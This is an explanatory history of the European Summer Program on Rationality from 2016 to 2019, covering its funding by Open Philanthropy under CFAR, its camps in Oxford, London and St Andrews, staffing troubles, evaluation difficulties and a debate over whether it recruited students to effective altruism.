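# The European Summer Program on Rationality: founding and early years under CFAR, 2016 to 2019

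## How did a European version of SPARC come about in 2016?

The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) is a residential summer camp for mathematically talented teenagers. Students aged 16 to 19 from any country can apply. According to ESPR's *FAQ*, around 30 students and about a dozen staff usually attend, for ten days at a country house in Somerset, England. The subject is applied rationality, which means using ideas from probability, decision theory and psychology to form beliefs and make decisions in daily life. Sessions cover information theory, cryptography, game theory, communication skills, judgment under uncertainty and artificial intelligence. Tuition, meals and lodging are free, and some students get help with travel costs. FABRIC, an educational nonprofit in Prague, runs the camp with funding from Carina Initiatives.

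The camp began in 2016 as EuroSPARC, the European counterpart to an American camp called SPARC. For its first three summers it operated under the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In 2019 Jan Kulveit became director and the camp moved to its own Czech organisation. Most public information about its start comes from CFAR and the camp's funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), both of which had an interest in the camp.

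### CFAR and SPARC

Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR in 2012. It grew out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. CFAR mainly ran workshops where adults learned about cognitive biases (predictable errors in human judgment) and practised mental habits meant to counter them. It had a little experience in Europe before 2016. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, which Issa Rice began, lists CFAR's first European workshops in the United Kingdom in November 2014.

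SPARC is the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, a camp for gifted high school students in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first camp lasted a week in August 2012, and from 2013 it ran for nearly two weeks each summer. Many of its students had scored highly in national or international mathematics competitions. CFAR (2017) roughly divided the classes into those that were like mathematics and those that were like its own workshops.

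AI risk was part of the American camp before the European one existed. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the same problem, gave SPARC a three-year grant. According to the project's published summary, the program would emphasize AI, correcting cognitive biases, and choosing a career that does a lot of good, with AI safety research as a primary consideration. Many classes would cover AI and related technical fields, and two would cover the effects of AI on society.

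CFAR was SPARC's fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and administers money for a project without charitable status of its own. The sponsor is responsible for the accounts, but the project's own people still run the project. So when Open Philanthropy decided in May 2016 to give SPARC $304,000 over two years, the grant went to CFAR.

Open Philanthropy's page on that grant, *Center for Applied Rationality*, lists five key people at SPARC. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral candidate in computer science at Berkeley, was program manager. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in AI at Stanford, led corporate fundraising. The other three were Critch, Salamon and Yan Zhang, a visiting assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley. Only Salamon received pay for the work, and her main job was directing CFAR.

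SPARC therefore had its own team, but the team was closely tied to CFAR. Critch and Salamon had co-founded CFAR, and Zhang was a curriculum consultant there. CFAR says it had "helped run" SPARC every year since 2012. Open Philanthropy described SPARC as three years old in 2016, but Timelines Wiki lists four camps from 2012 to 2015. Open Philanthropy may not have counted the first camp, which was short.

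It was also a cheap operation. SPARC's total budget for 2015 was about $90,000, and it had no full-time staff and no reserve fund.

### The $120,000 pilot

In July 2016 Open Philanthropy made a second, much larger grant to CFAR, of $1,035,000 over two years. Of this, $915,000 was for workshops and improving CFAR as an organisation, and $120,000 was for a pilot of EuroSPARC. Open Philanthropy described EuroSPARC as an eight-day summer program in Europe for mathematically gifted high school students, run by CFAR and modelled on SPARC.

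The pilot made up a little under 12 percent of the total, all of it in the first year. The second-year budget included $360,000 for organisational improvements and $47,500 towards a new employee's pay, but nothing for a second European camp.

The plan was for 10 instructors and roughly 20 students. The money would pay for the program, travel, and the instructors' time, including preparation. Students would attend free and could get travel support if they needed it. The $120,000 works out to about $6,000 per student, or about $750 per student per day.

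That figure is better read as an upper limit on the cost of a place, because Open Philanthropy set aside part of the $120,000 for unexpected expenses or CFAR's general support and did not publish how large that part was. The budget was still generous next to that of SPARC, which had spent less in 2015 on a longer program. Pay probably explains some of the gap, since SPARC relied mostly on volunteers, while EuroSPARC planned to pay its teachers and have one instructor for every two students.

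All these numbers are planned figures. The grant page describes the camp as still to come "this summer", but the public learned of the grant only after the camp. CFAR wrote in its website announcement, *Grant from Open Philanthropy Project*, that it had already run EuroSPARC with the first portion of the money. Neither page gives the final cost.

### Why the funder paid

Open Philanthropy was interested in CFAR mainly because of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. The grant was one of a small number in 2016 meant to expand and support that community. Open Philanthropy believed that CFAR's workshops introduced people to effective altruism or tied them more closely to it. Some participants might then change careers to work on large problems, above all the risk that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. CFAR was also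 keen to bring more talented people into work on AI risk.

The grant page offers three pieces of evidence that this had already happened:

- CFAR's workshops seemed to have played a significant part in the founding of the Future of Life Institute. This rested on conversations with CFAR and on comments by Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders.
- A summer fellowship that CFAR ran for MIRI in 2015 appeared to have recruited researchers for MIRI.
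- The founder of Wave, a company that lowers the cost of sending money abroad, had called CFAR influential in its success.

Open Philanthropy said only that these cases were plausible. At the time of the decision, it guessed that one of them, recruiting for MIRI, might be quite valuable. By the time the page was published, it had completed an evaluation of MIRI and thought the value was substantially lower, though it remained quite unsure.

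All three examples concern CFAR's work in general, and none involves a camp for teenagers. The page has no separate case for EuroSPARC. The closest is the argument Open Philanthropy had made for SPARC two months earlier. The funder expected the camp to broaden the horizons of some students with extremely high potential, and was especially interested in whether they would become more aware of effective altruism and AI risk. It admitted that SPARC's impact was hard to judge because the program was young and the students were still at school. It was persuaded by the quality of the students and its high opinion of several instructors.

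Open Philanthropy probably funded the European pilot for the same reasons, since it saw the pilot as a version of the same camp. Its knowledge of the teachers may not have been one of those reasons, though. Open Philanthropy knew SPARC's teachers and named the people who ran the camp, but its page on the EuroSPARC funding names no instructors, so it is unclear whether it had formed a view of the people who would teach in Europe.

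The funder judged CFAR's management and operations to be "below the standards that we normally expect from our grantees" and had seen only limited improvement over the previous two years. Much of the grant was meant to address this by paying for higher salaries, an executive assistant, someone to handle operations, and outside accountants. CFAR did not dispute the criticism. It wrote that it should probably have done some of the work earlier, and it promised to replace its makeshift systems for accounting and financial reports.

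These doubts also applied to the summer camps. Open Philanthropy's main reservation about the SPARC grant was that CFAR would manage a new employee who was to spend half their time on CFAR's operations and half on SPARC's logistics. With EuroSPARC, Open Philanthropy was paying an organisation whose management it distrusted to set up a new residential program on another continent. It accepted the risk because it shared CFAR's goals, thought CFAR had already drawn some talented people to the right causes, and believed that lack of money was a large part of CFAR's problems.

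Open Philanthropy's understanding was that the camp "would be unlikely to go ahead this year without our support". CFAR's finances make this believable. Its winter 2015 fundraising drive had gone badly and left very small reserves, and $120,000 was more than SPARC's whole annual budget. But Open Philanthropy had talked mainly with Salamon, along with other contacts in the EA community, and an applicant has good reason to say that a project depends on the grant. The claim also covers only 2016, so a camp with other backers in a later year remained possible.

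The funder wrote down three questions to ask after the camp: whether EuroSPARC had attracted a good group of students, whether the students had enjoyed it, and whether SPARC's instructors thought it had succeeded overall.

This was a low standard, and an odd one given the purpose of the funding. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how many of CFAR's adult alumni had changed their plans and which changes were most significant, but it asked nothing similar about the teenagers. The omission is defensible, because nobody can learn much about a high school student's career a few months after an eight-day camp, and a pilot first has to show that it can find students and keep them happy. But a yes to all three questions would not have shown that the camp brought anyone closer to effective altruism or to work on AI risk. The camp was also absent from the milestones for renewing CFAR's grant, which covered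 impact figures for CFAR's alumni, bookkeeping, regular reports and fundraising.

Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality European Summer Program on Rationality*, the short page on its next grant for the camp, from May 2017, does not answer these questions. The decision to fund the camp again suggests that Open Philanthropy was satisfied, but does not show why.

### Who started it

Neither the funder's pages nor CFAR's announcement and its review of 2017 name the person who proposed EuroSPARC or the person who directed it. ESPR's own brief history names nobody before Kulveit, who became the "new director" in 2019, which implies that there was an earlier one. The current staff page lists one instructor who attended the 2016 camp as a student, Stag Lynn, but credits nobody with starting the camp.

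Salamon is the only CFAR employee whom Open Philanthropy names in its account of the grant investigation, but this does not show that she founded EuroSPARC. She was CFAR's executive director at the time, and the conversations were about a grant of more than a million dollars, of which the camp was a minor part. Nick Beckstead, the other person named, was Open Philanthropy's investigator. CFAR's written proposal might show who founded the camp, but Open Philanthropy lists only a redacted version among its sources.

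### From EuroSPARC to ESPR

The name EuroSPARC was used for only one camp. By 7 February 2017, the organisers were advertising the next summer's camp under a new name. Their call for applications, *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)* (2017), describes the program as the successor to EuroSPARC and says that CFAR sponsors it.

At the end of that year, CFAR wrote that the camp had taken its own name because the European team and the American SPARC team had little overlap. This makes sense if SPARC is thought of as a particular group of people more than as a type of camp. Christiano, Steinhardt, Zhang and the others had built SPARC's reputation largely as volunteers, and a European camp under the same name with mostly different staff would have been trading on it.

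According to CFAR, the 2016 camp in Oxford had much the same structure as SPARC and sought similar students, but included slightly more CFAR-like material. CFAR did not give this difference as a reason for the new name.

Accounts of the camp's relationship to SPARC differ slightly. In 2016 Open Philanthropy described EuroSPARC as "modeled on" SPARC, but by May 2017 it described the renamed camp, ESPR, as only "partly modeled" on it. ESPR says the first camp was both inspired by SPARC and affiliated with it, but does not explain the affiliation. ESPR still calls SPARC its sister camp, and Zhang, who now directs SPARC, is ESPR's senior advisor. FABRIC and SPARC also run a joint camp called WARP, which alternates each year between Europe and the United States.

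## Who attended the camps of 2016 to 2018, who taught them, and where?

The camp was held in Oxford in 2016, London in 2017, and St Andrews, Scotland, in 2018. It lasted about a week in the first year and two weeks after that. No full list of dates, students or staff is public for any of the three camps. The planned student numbers come from the funder, and the only later estimates come from two former students who joined the staff.

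| Year | Place | Dates | Length | Students planned | Students who came |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Oxford | Summer, exact dates unknown | 8 days (planned) | About 20 | Unknown |
| 2017 | London | August, exact dates unknown | 2 weeks | About 40 | About 30 to 35 (inferred) |
| 2018 | St Andrews | July (planned for 16 to 29 July) | 2 weeks | About 40 | Probably 20 to 30 |

### Oxford, London and St Andrews

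The Oxford camp is the least documented. Nobody seems to have published attendance figures, so the plan in Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* is the only guide to its size. Owen Shen attended as a student and joined the staff the next year. Shen's *Unofficial ESPR Post-mortem*, a personal review of the 2017 camp that neither ESPR nor CFAR endorsed, is the fullest account of any of these summers.

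Shen remembered Oxford as the more close-knit of the first two camps, and thought language was the simplest explanation. The 2017 camp took more students, from a wider range of countries, and English worked less well as a common language. No source lists the countries for either year. The first camp probably had some students from outside Europe, since Shen mentions having been in the San Francisco Bay Area and, because of that, getting involved early in the rationality community (the loose network of people around CFAR and the web forum LessWrong).

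The organisers began advertising the 2017 camp before they had set exact dates. The February call, *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)*, announced a camp at a college near London in the second half of August, starting by the 23rd and lasting at least a week. Shen reports that it lasted two weeks, but does not name the college or give the dates.

Open Philanthropy expected about 40 students at the two-week camp, but the real number was probably lower. In estimating how many students had benefited, Shen put one group at 67 percent, or about 20 people, and a smaller one at 17 percent, or about 6. These rough figures imply a total of 30 and 35 students, respectively.

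In spring 2018 CFAR gave 16 to 29 July as tentative dates for the third camp. A newsletter from that August, CFAR (2018), confirms that the camp ran for two weeks in July in St Andrews, but does not confirm the exact dates. Nuño Sempere, a former student who returned as a junior counsellor, wrote in *On an RCT for ESPR* of "being in Edimburgh" that year. St Andrews is across the Firth of Forth from Edinburgh, so Sempere was probably using the name of the better-known city.

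Sempere's drafts are also the only source for the size of the 2018 camp. *ESPR-Evaluation Writeup* (Sempere, October 2018) assumed 20 to 30 students a year to calculate how many years of camps it would take to test ESPR's effects with a randomised controlled trial, in which places are assigned by chance. This is a round number and not a head count, but Sempere knew the camp, and the figure is again below 40.

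### How students got in

A detailed account of selection exists only for the 2017 camp. The process began with advertising. *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)* invited high school students from all over the world who would be aged 16 to 19 on 15 August 2017. It asked for "exceptionally strong reasoning skills" and a desire to understand the world, and did not mention prizes or medals. Shen explains that in practice the camp concentrated on high achievers, such as students who had done well in national and international mathematics competitions. Neither source specifies where the organisers advertised.

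Students applied online. Early applications were due by 1 March, and the organisers planned to announce the camp's dates and length only after that. The camp was free, as it is now, and offered help with travel.

The last step was an interview. Shen, who handled part of the admissions work and interviewed candidates, was unsure afterwards how much the interviews had achieved. The organisers had made guesses about particular applicants, such as who would add to the atmosphere of the camp, and only some of these proved right. Shen suspected that much of the selection had already happened through advertising, because the camp advertised in places that reached mostly capable students. If so, the twentieth-best candidate might have been hard to tell from the fiftieth. The comparison suggests at least 50 serious candidates, though Shen may have picked the numbers only to illustrate the point.

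Shen still defended the interviews on the ground that they rarely turned away someone good, but admitted that this part of the judgement was subjective. It is hard to see how an interviewer could know this, since the staff spent two weeks with the students they admitted and could see which choices had been mistakes, but had no such chance with the people they rejected.

The 2018 camp kept the same age range. The post *ESPR 2018 Applications Are Open!* (2018) described the students as talented in "math / science / other things" and promised a relaxed environment. Its author had been a student in 2016 and had helped with the camp in 2017, which is consistent with Shen being the author. CFAR invited students interested in "math, cognition, world-saving, and rationality". After the 2017 camp, Shen wanted to give more weight to applicants' attitudes and less to their technical ability, but there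 is no public account of how the organisers chose students in 2018.

### Classes

CFAR distinguished math-like classes from CFAR-like ones but gave no examples from Oxford. Class titles from later camps make the difference clearer. According to CFAR, students in 2018 could learn about deep learning algorithms (the methods behind most modern AI) and quantum physics. That year's invitation to apply also advertised Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and decision theory, the formal study of how to choose under uncertainty. All of these subjects would suit a mathematics camp.

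Murphyjitsu, which CFAR also lists for 2018, is a typical CFAR class. Its name combines jujitsu with Murphy's law, which says that whatever can go wrong will. The student takes a plan, imagines that some time has passed and the plan has failed, and asks what most likely went wrong. The student then changes the plan to prevent that failure and repeats the exercise until failure would be surprising. Another 2018 class was called "Defense Against the Dark Arts", after a school subject in the Harry Potter books. CFAR described it only as "the rationality version", but it was presumably about resisting manipulation.

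Some of the teaching fell between the two kinds. Sempere quotes a former student, by then a junior counsellor, who remembered betting and prediction markets as cures for overconfidence. Someone who is 90 percent sure of a claim should be willing to risk nine pounds to win one, because on average a bet at those odds breaks even. A student who claims to be 90 percent sure but refuses the bet has reason to doubt that confidence, and one who accepts many such bets and loses a third of them has stronger evidence of being overconfident. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate of how likely the event is.

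The same student mentioned a class called Units of Exchange, on spending time and money sensibly, and a general habit of asking people for examples so that nobody could rely on abstract words alone. The student also thought that many of the useful techniques came from conversations at the camp rather than from classes. The student was a fan of the camp and reported writing these recollections in 15 minutes, but they are among the few descriptions of the teaching by someone who attended the classes.

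The 2017 program was broad even by the camp's standards. Shen lists machine learning, cognitive psychology, effective altruism, cryptocurrencies and salsa dancing, and warns, half joking, that everything but the dancing might be unrepresentative. Two guest speakers spoke about effective altruism and existential risk, the dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. The 2018 camp, held far from Oxford, had a panel on AI risk but no speaker from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied such dangers. Sempere made a note to invite someone from the institute the following year.

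The variety of subjects made it hard for students in London to tell which ideas the staff considered important, and Shen often heard them say that they had no idea how they would explain the camp to their friends and family. The staff could have told students to pick out whatever was useful to them, but did not stress this at the time. The mix of countries also made teaching harder, at least at first, because students arrived with different ideas of how to behave towards a teacher. Even so, many students told Shen that meeting people from other cultures was one of the best parts of the camp.

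### Activities that students ran

In 2017 the students also taught some classes themselves, during afternoon time that the staff set aside. They gave one another challenges called Quests. The staff encouraged every student to give a Lightning Talk of about two minutes on any subject, and Shen mentions talks on English tea, Wales and Freud.

One unusual activity was Social Engineering, named after the computer security term for tricking people into giving away passwords or access. Students went out into London and tried to persuade companies to do something nice for the group. Shen does not describe how these attempts went, but says the student projects as a whole led to free lunches and a guest speaker, among other things.

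Shen considered the Lightning Talks and Social Engineering two of the most successful activities of this type, and wished there had been more. Students had more of a stake in something they had thought up themselves, and the results were often impressive. Shen still felt that the camp had favoured learning over doing. Student projects remain part of the program. ESPR says participants at past camps have run their own lectures and got the scientist Stephen Wolfram to give an online talk, but it does not say in which year.

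### The staff

The public record names none of the 2016 instructors. The only person it mentions working at the camp is CFAR's data analyst, who, according to Sempere, did operations work such as logistics. This was probably Dan Keys, whom CFAR names as its research analyst in 2017.

Shen worked on admissions, communications and logistics before the London camp and was a counsellor during it. Luke Raskopf taught there, which CFAR says is how he came to the organisation. He became an intern at CFAR in January 2018 and then a full-time employee. Stag Lynn, like Shen a student in 2016, was on the staff every year from 2017 to 2021, according to ESPR, which does not give Lynn's role in the early years. The other biographies on ESPR's staff page do not show whether those people taught at the first three camps.

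At least one other student from Oxford returned as a counsellor in 2017 along with Shen, who counted this among the bright spots of the camp. By 2018 it was established practice for alumni to return in this role. Sempere describes junior counsellors as alumni who had some responsibility and kept improving their own reasoning skills. The camp had little money for staff, and this practice gave it helpers who already knew how it worked. Some of them were barely older than the teenagers they looked after.

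According to Sempere, most of the people who ran the camp were volunteers, and some instructors came in to give classes. The planned budget for 2016, however, included pay for instructors. Both could be true if the camp paid some of its teachers and relied on volunteers for most other work, but no source records who was paid in 2017 or 2018. CFAR contributed some of its own staff in 2018, and Raskopf was due to help organise the camp that year.

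### Trouble behind the scenes in 2017

Shen thought the biggest problem among the staff in London was that nobody had settled what each role involved. When the camp began, counsellors, instructors and operations staff still did not agree on who should do which tasks, and people with the same title ended up doing quite different work. It was just as unclear what they would get in return, and Shen felt that the rewards did not match the effort.

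The preparations had taken eight months, and people's expectations changed along the way. Some did far more than they had signed up for and wanted more in return, while others lost motivation. The organisers could not always keep their earlier promises or reward hard work with the job someone wanted. Shen gives the example of an outstanding instructor who asks to try operations but would probably not be much use there. Some volunteers left, although Shen does not say how many or whether the confusion over roles was the reason. There were also setbacks that could have ended the camp. Staff fixed them just in time, but Shen does not say what they were.

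The clearest example is transport. Shortly before the camp, someone had to work out how the students would get around. Shen had some spare time and put the available information into a spreadsheet, which made Shen the obvious person for each later step. Each step added to what a newcomer would have to learn, so it always seemed quicker for Shen to do the work than to explain it to someone else. Shen admits that training a second person early on would have saved time.

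Shen concluded from this that leaving tasks open to everyone punishes whoever volunteers first, even though it feels fair and friendly. Each person is better off waiting for someone else to step forward, and whoever does gets more and more work until they become resentful or burn out. Shen had once liked the idea of a team in which everyone does everything, but now preferred to have someone at the top assign tasks explicitly.

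This account comes from one person, Shen, who ended up with too much work and was sometimes unhappy about it. Shen noted that it was the only public write-up by anyone who had worked on the camp, and that colleagues who had also done a great deal saw some things differently. Their disagreements were mainly about the camp's goals rather than the division of labour. Shen enjoyed the camp overall, and students rated Shen the easiest staff member to interact with.

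The size of the job makes the account easier to believe. The 2016 plan, with 20 students for eight days, came to about 160 student-days. Two weeks with 30 to 35 students comes to 420 to 490, or roughly three times as much food, supervision and transport. A small team can run an eight-day camp by helping wherever needed, but this is much harder over two weeks with a larger and more international group of students. After the 2018 camp, CFAR wrote that the program was becoming "leaner and more efficient", but did not explain what the organisers had changed.

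## What was the camp for, and did it work?

The people behind the 2017 camp wanted different things from it. In the call for applications, *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)*, the organisers said the "ultimate goal" was to show how rigorous, quantitative skills apply outside the classroom. Students would ask how to understand their own behaviour and think more clearly in pursuit of their goals. The call did not mention effective altruism or existential risk.

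Another reason Open Philanthropy gave for its May 2017 grant was that it expected the camp to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact" and perhaps lead them to do more good. CFAR staff reviewed the grant page before publication, so CFAR knew what its funder expected of the camp.

Shen originally wanted the camp to "churn out people" who would work on problems in rationality and effective altruism, partly because the 2016 camp had drawn Shen further into both. Shen favored this goal more than most of the staff did. Some colleagues wanted a more playful camp where students could explore many new ideas without the staff pushing particular ones. None of them seems to have published an account, so their view is known only through Shen, who disagreed with them at the time.

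The difference between these aims hardly mattered for much of the day, since a class on probability serves all of them. It mattered more for judging whether the camp had succeeded. If a student learned to reason more carefully and then concluded that effective altruism was mistaken, the camp would have met its advertised goal but not Shen's original one.

### Arguing about goals during the camp

The organisers started with a fairly vague mission statement so that people with different backgrounds could join. Everyone supported it in public, but their more specific goals conflicted. As a result, even after the students arrived, the staff were still discussing what values the camp should have.

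Shen thought the staff should have stated their goals at the start and negotiated. For example, someone who cared about effective altruism could have settled for a few sessions on it, knowing there would be no more. Without such agreements, the staff kept falling back on the broad mission statement, and many did not get what they had hoped for. Shen partly blamed this for the scattered program, since each new subject took attention from the others.

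The objections changed the camp. Shen wrote that it ended up quite different from "CFAR, but for super smart high school students", and did not regret this. The objections also changed Shen's goal, and Shen came to care mainly that students thought about helping others, regarding effectiveness and rationality as "merely nice-to-haves". Shen would now ask whether a student was likely to do exciting work that benefited others, to care about helping people, and to spend time with people on humanitarian projects.

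Shen gave two reasons for the change. Shen now expected fewer students to adopt a whole set of ideas, and also had doubts about whether the frameworks of effective altruism and the rationality community were correct. If the frameworks were wrong, it would be useful to have people with similar values looking elsewhere.

Shen had not entirely settled on the new position. When a reader asked about it, Shen said that for someone who cared only about impact, making altruistic people more effective might be a better bet than making clever people more altruistic. That reply supports teaching effectiveness, which Shen had just made a lower priority. Shen also still thought the camp could teach many of CFAR's skills.

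### What the 2017 figures measure

The best figure from 2017 comes from a survey of the students, in which 72 percent of respondents answered 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked how glad they were that they had attended. Shen does not say when the students responded or how many did, but if everyone in a group of 30 to 35 responded, that would be about 22 to 25 students.

This is good evidence that most students liked the camp, but weak evidence that it changed them. Students might have given two free weeks with interesting people a high score even if the classes had no lasting effect.

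Shen also estimated how many students had benefited, using survey answers and personal impressions. Shen put the share who had come away with "some kind of takeaway" at about 67 percent, or 20 students, and the share who had gained a lot in terms of effective altruism or rationality at about 17 percent, or 6 students. These are one staff member's judgements, and the percentages look like rough fractions, two thirds and one sixth.

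The larger estimate must also include some fairly small benefits. Shen wrote in the same review that it was "not clear that our participants got much in the way of concrete takeaways".

Shen knew that a student's own benefit was only one way to judge the camp, and ranked four measures from easiest to hardest:

1. how much the student improved the camp for others
2. what the student took away from it
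3. how much better this was than whatever the student would otherwise have done that summer
4. how much good the student goes on to do in the world

The estimates of 67 and 17 percent concern only what students took away from the camp. Open Philanthropy was paying mainly for the good students would later do, which was the hardest of the four to measure. It was easier to study whether the camp was better than another way of spending the summer, but that required a comparison with similar teenagers who had not attended, and the organisers had no such comparison.

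### Students who already knew the ideas

According to Shen, most of the students who turned out well in terms of effective altruism and rationality had come across these ideas before they arrived. The same seemed true of the 2016 camp, and Shen was an example. If Shen meant the six students in the smaller estimate, at most two of them were new to the ideas.

The camp may have helped such students more than others, as Shen thought, by giving them time to think about the ideas and a chance to meet people who shared them. But they may already have been on their way into the community, in which case they would have joined it without the camp. Shen, who admitted to a probable bias towards like-minded people, may also have noticed their progress more.

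A reader asked whether these students would have become involved anyway. Shen thought that most of the 2017 group would not have become more involved, because they came from places without strong local communities. One of those students replied that they had already known the ideas and would have given significant time and money to effective altruism without ESPR, even with no community nearby. The student acknowledged that the camp might lead to more contact with others in the movement, and suggested that Shen include the question in a survey.

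The only direct testimony on this point went against Shen's guess. It cannot settle the matter, because it came from one student, and one who volunteered an answer on LessWrong. Shen said that seeing students with little previous connection to the ideas suddenly become very involved would be a reason to admit more newcomers, but it was not clear that this had happened.

Shen nevertheless came to think that, for anyone who cared about impact, it was generally worth giving up some technical ability to get students who already knew about effective altruism or rationality. Admissions had favoured mathematical talent. One argument for that policy was that people at the top of their fields make most of the important discoveries, so it matters what ethics the cleverest people hold in 20 years' time. Shen believed this reasoning was present in some form, but did not think the organisers had ever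 adopted it explicitly. Shen later disowned it.

This is sensible if the camp gives such students a push they would not get elsewhere. If they would have become involved anyway, admitting more of them would make the results look better without making the camp more useful. The 2017 figures do not show which is the case, and Shen warned that two camps might be too small a sample to support the opinion.

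Shen also suspected that roughly the same 67 and 17 percent would have benefited whichever students the organisers picked. The share who "take well to crazy-sounding ideas" seemed about the same in any group. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to favour prior exposure, because selecting for exposure should raise that share if exposure predicts who will take to the ideas. Both could be true if interviewers are bad at judging a stranger's character but can easily find out what an applicant has read.

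### Why a proper test was difficult

In 2018 Sempere, a counsellor who also taught probability and betting at the camp, tried to design a better test of whether the camp worked. The existing evidence was mostly profiles of successful alumni. Sempere pointed out that the applicants were so bright that many would have done well without the camp. Sempere would have felt uncomfortable using this evidence to recommend that the camp expand.

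One solution was to assign suitable applicants at random to this year's camp or next year's, and compare those who had attended with those still waiting. But the camp was too small for such a trial to reliably detect anything but a large effect. In *Power calculations*, Sempere calculated that a trial with results from 20 students who had attended and 20 who had not would have a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect, at the usual 5 percent level of significance, only if the effect was at least about 1.05 standard deviations. That would move an average student above about 85 percent of the comparison group.

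Few educational programs come close to this. An uncontrolled CFAR study of its adult workshops found that life satisfaction rose by 0.17 standard deviations. The number of people needed in each group is roughly 21 divided by the square of the effect, so detecting 0.17 would take about 730 students and 730 controls, or 24 years of camps at 30 students a year. A two-week camp might affect teenagers more than a short workshop affects adults, but even an effect three times as large would require about 80 students in each group.

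Sempere also suggested recording the classes, sending them to bright students elsewhere and answering their questions. This would have tested a theory that Shen mentioned but did not endorse, that most of the camp's value came from bringing clever people together. If students learned as much from the recordings, most of the value probably came from the classes, which could be taught far more cheaply by recording. Sempere had heard that some CFAR instructors strongly believed in teaching face to face, perhaps partly because of a small trial in 2012 whose results Sempere could not find.

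Sempere worried that the funder, Open Philanthropy, was making the problem worse. If it preferred weak evidence now to stronger evidence in two or three years, the camp had little reason to run a trial.

ESPR was not unusual in this. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a later review of 17 programs that train people for AI safety, found that none had published a comparison group of any kind, though it did not cover ESPR. It recommended following up applicants who had narrowly missed a place. The 2017 camp was well suited to such a comparison, because Shen thought the twentieth-best candidate might have differed little from the fiftieth. The comparison would have been small and imperfect, but better than none.

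### Was it recruitment?

The sharpest criticism of the camp's aims came from a LessWrong commenter on Shen's post-mortem, who had once helped run children's holidays for a Christian organisation. The holidays combined activities such as computer programming with religious teaching, and the commenter had been uncomfortable that many of the team thought the real point was to convert the children. The commenter felt the same discomfort at Shen's statement that the point of ESPR was to get more people thinking altruistically.

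The argument started from the premise that the students had agreed to give up their time for a program that offered to help them think more clearly, and that the staff owed them that program. Shen accepted this and wrote that "claiming one thing and having camp be about another thing" was bad.

The commenter thought staff could hope that students would become more altruistic, but that if this was the event's real purpose, the students were there under false pretences. Although the commenter thought it would be good to have more rationalists and more people who thought like effective altruists, they objected to the method, which would work just as well for the Roman Catholic Church if the camp had different staff.

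Teaching and recruitment are hard to tell apart in practice, because a talk on existential risk could be either. A reasonable test is whether the organisers would be willing to advertise the aim. The commenter expected that a camp advertised as a way to become more altruistic would get few applicants, most of them already very altruistic. If so, organisers with that aim would have a motive to keep quiet about it.

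The commenter's evidence was Shen's own language, such as the question of whether to "rope newcomers into the community" and the claim that crazy-sounding ideas made up at least 30 percent of the camp. None of this shows that ESPR was recruiting covertly, and the commenter did not claim that it was. Shen later became less sure of the remark about crazy ideas, and replied that the post had confused personal goals with those of the organisation. Shen said that the camp had included the two talks on effective altruism and existential risk, but that the classes had generally covered the advertised mathematical and psychological subjects. By Shen's account, many colleagues had objected to pushing an agenda, so Shen had not tried very hard to sell any ideas and had concentrated on being a good counsellor.

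The range of classes supports this reply, but Shen's account of the motives is harder to check. Shen admitted that a claim made after the criticism would look suspect.

The commenter was only partly reassured. By Shen's account, the camp had kept to its advertised purpose because enough of the staff insisted on it, and a future team might not. The commenter also thought it a bad sign that so many colleagues had felt the need to object. Shen described people who resisted an agenda but mentioned no rule that would have stopped one. This is the strongest part of the criticism, because it holds even if everything Shen said about 2017 is true.

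The last step was a prediction that covert recruitment would defeat itself. Staff who disliked it would leave, and those who remained would be more comfortable with it. Good students would notice and stay away, until the camp attracted mainly people who already agreed. Shen accepted this as a valid worry. Some volunteers left in 2017, but there is no evidence that they left for this reason, and nothing from these years tests the prediction about students. Still, Shen's proposal to favour applicants who already knew the ideas would have deliberately moved the camp towards the same result.

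By the end of the exchange, Shen largely agreed with the commenter and called the post's views on impact flawed, or at least bad to carry out fully at ESPR. Shen still thought it would be great if more students took up effective altruism and rationality.

Neither of them mentioned the funder, although it is relevant to Shen's defence. Shen's original goal was close to what Open Philanthropy hoped to get for its money, so Shen was not alone in holding it. By the commenter's standard, a funder may have hopes too, and Open Philanthropy stated its own publicly. But the call for applications went out three months before the 2017 grant, and a teenager applying to a free camp had little reason to look up who paid for it or why.

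Sempere estimated that effective altruism and existential risk took up about 10 percent of conversations in the summer of 2018, and wrote that the team "continued grappling" with the boundary between presenting an important problem and indoctrinating young people. The junior counsellor whom Sempere quoted on betting thought that the camp had made people consider working on AI alignment or founding a startup. But the counsellor thought effective altruism had probably affected the 2017 students more, because they had heard more about it.

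Later advertisements were more open about the subjects. Shen's invitation for 2018, *ESPR 2018 Applications Are Open!*, listed global health, and a later invitation, *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo apply by June 12th*, listed AI safety. The later team still described the goal as helping students sharpen their quantitative skills and gain practical techniques for all walks of life. When Open Philanthropy next funded ESPR, it classed the grant as part of its work to grow the community of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risks.

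## What did CFAR contribute, and how did the camp leave it in 2019?

CFAR was most closely involved in the camp's first year. SPARC (2016) left EuroSPARC out of its budget and called it "a separate CFAR program run distinct from SPARC". *Four free CFAR programs on applied rationality and AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed EuroSPARC among the programs CFAR would run that summer and gave its dates in Oxford as 19 to 26 July.

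The post described all four programs as "in various ways intended to help with EA/xrisk" ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). Besides the camp, they included a workshop for machine learning researchers and the summer fellowship for MIRI. So in 2016 CFAR was telling effective altruists that the camp served their aims. The organisers' call for students the following February did not mention those aims.

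CFAR also advertised the camp before Open Philanthropy made its grant in July. The post appeared while the fellowship, due to begin on 19 June, was still accepting applications, so it must have been published before that date. CFAR was either fairly confident of getting the money or willing to risk cancelling the camp.

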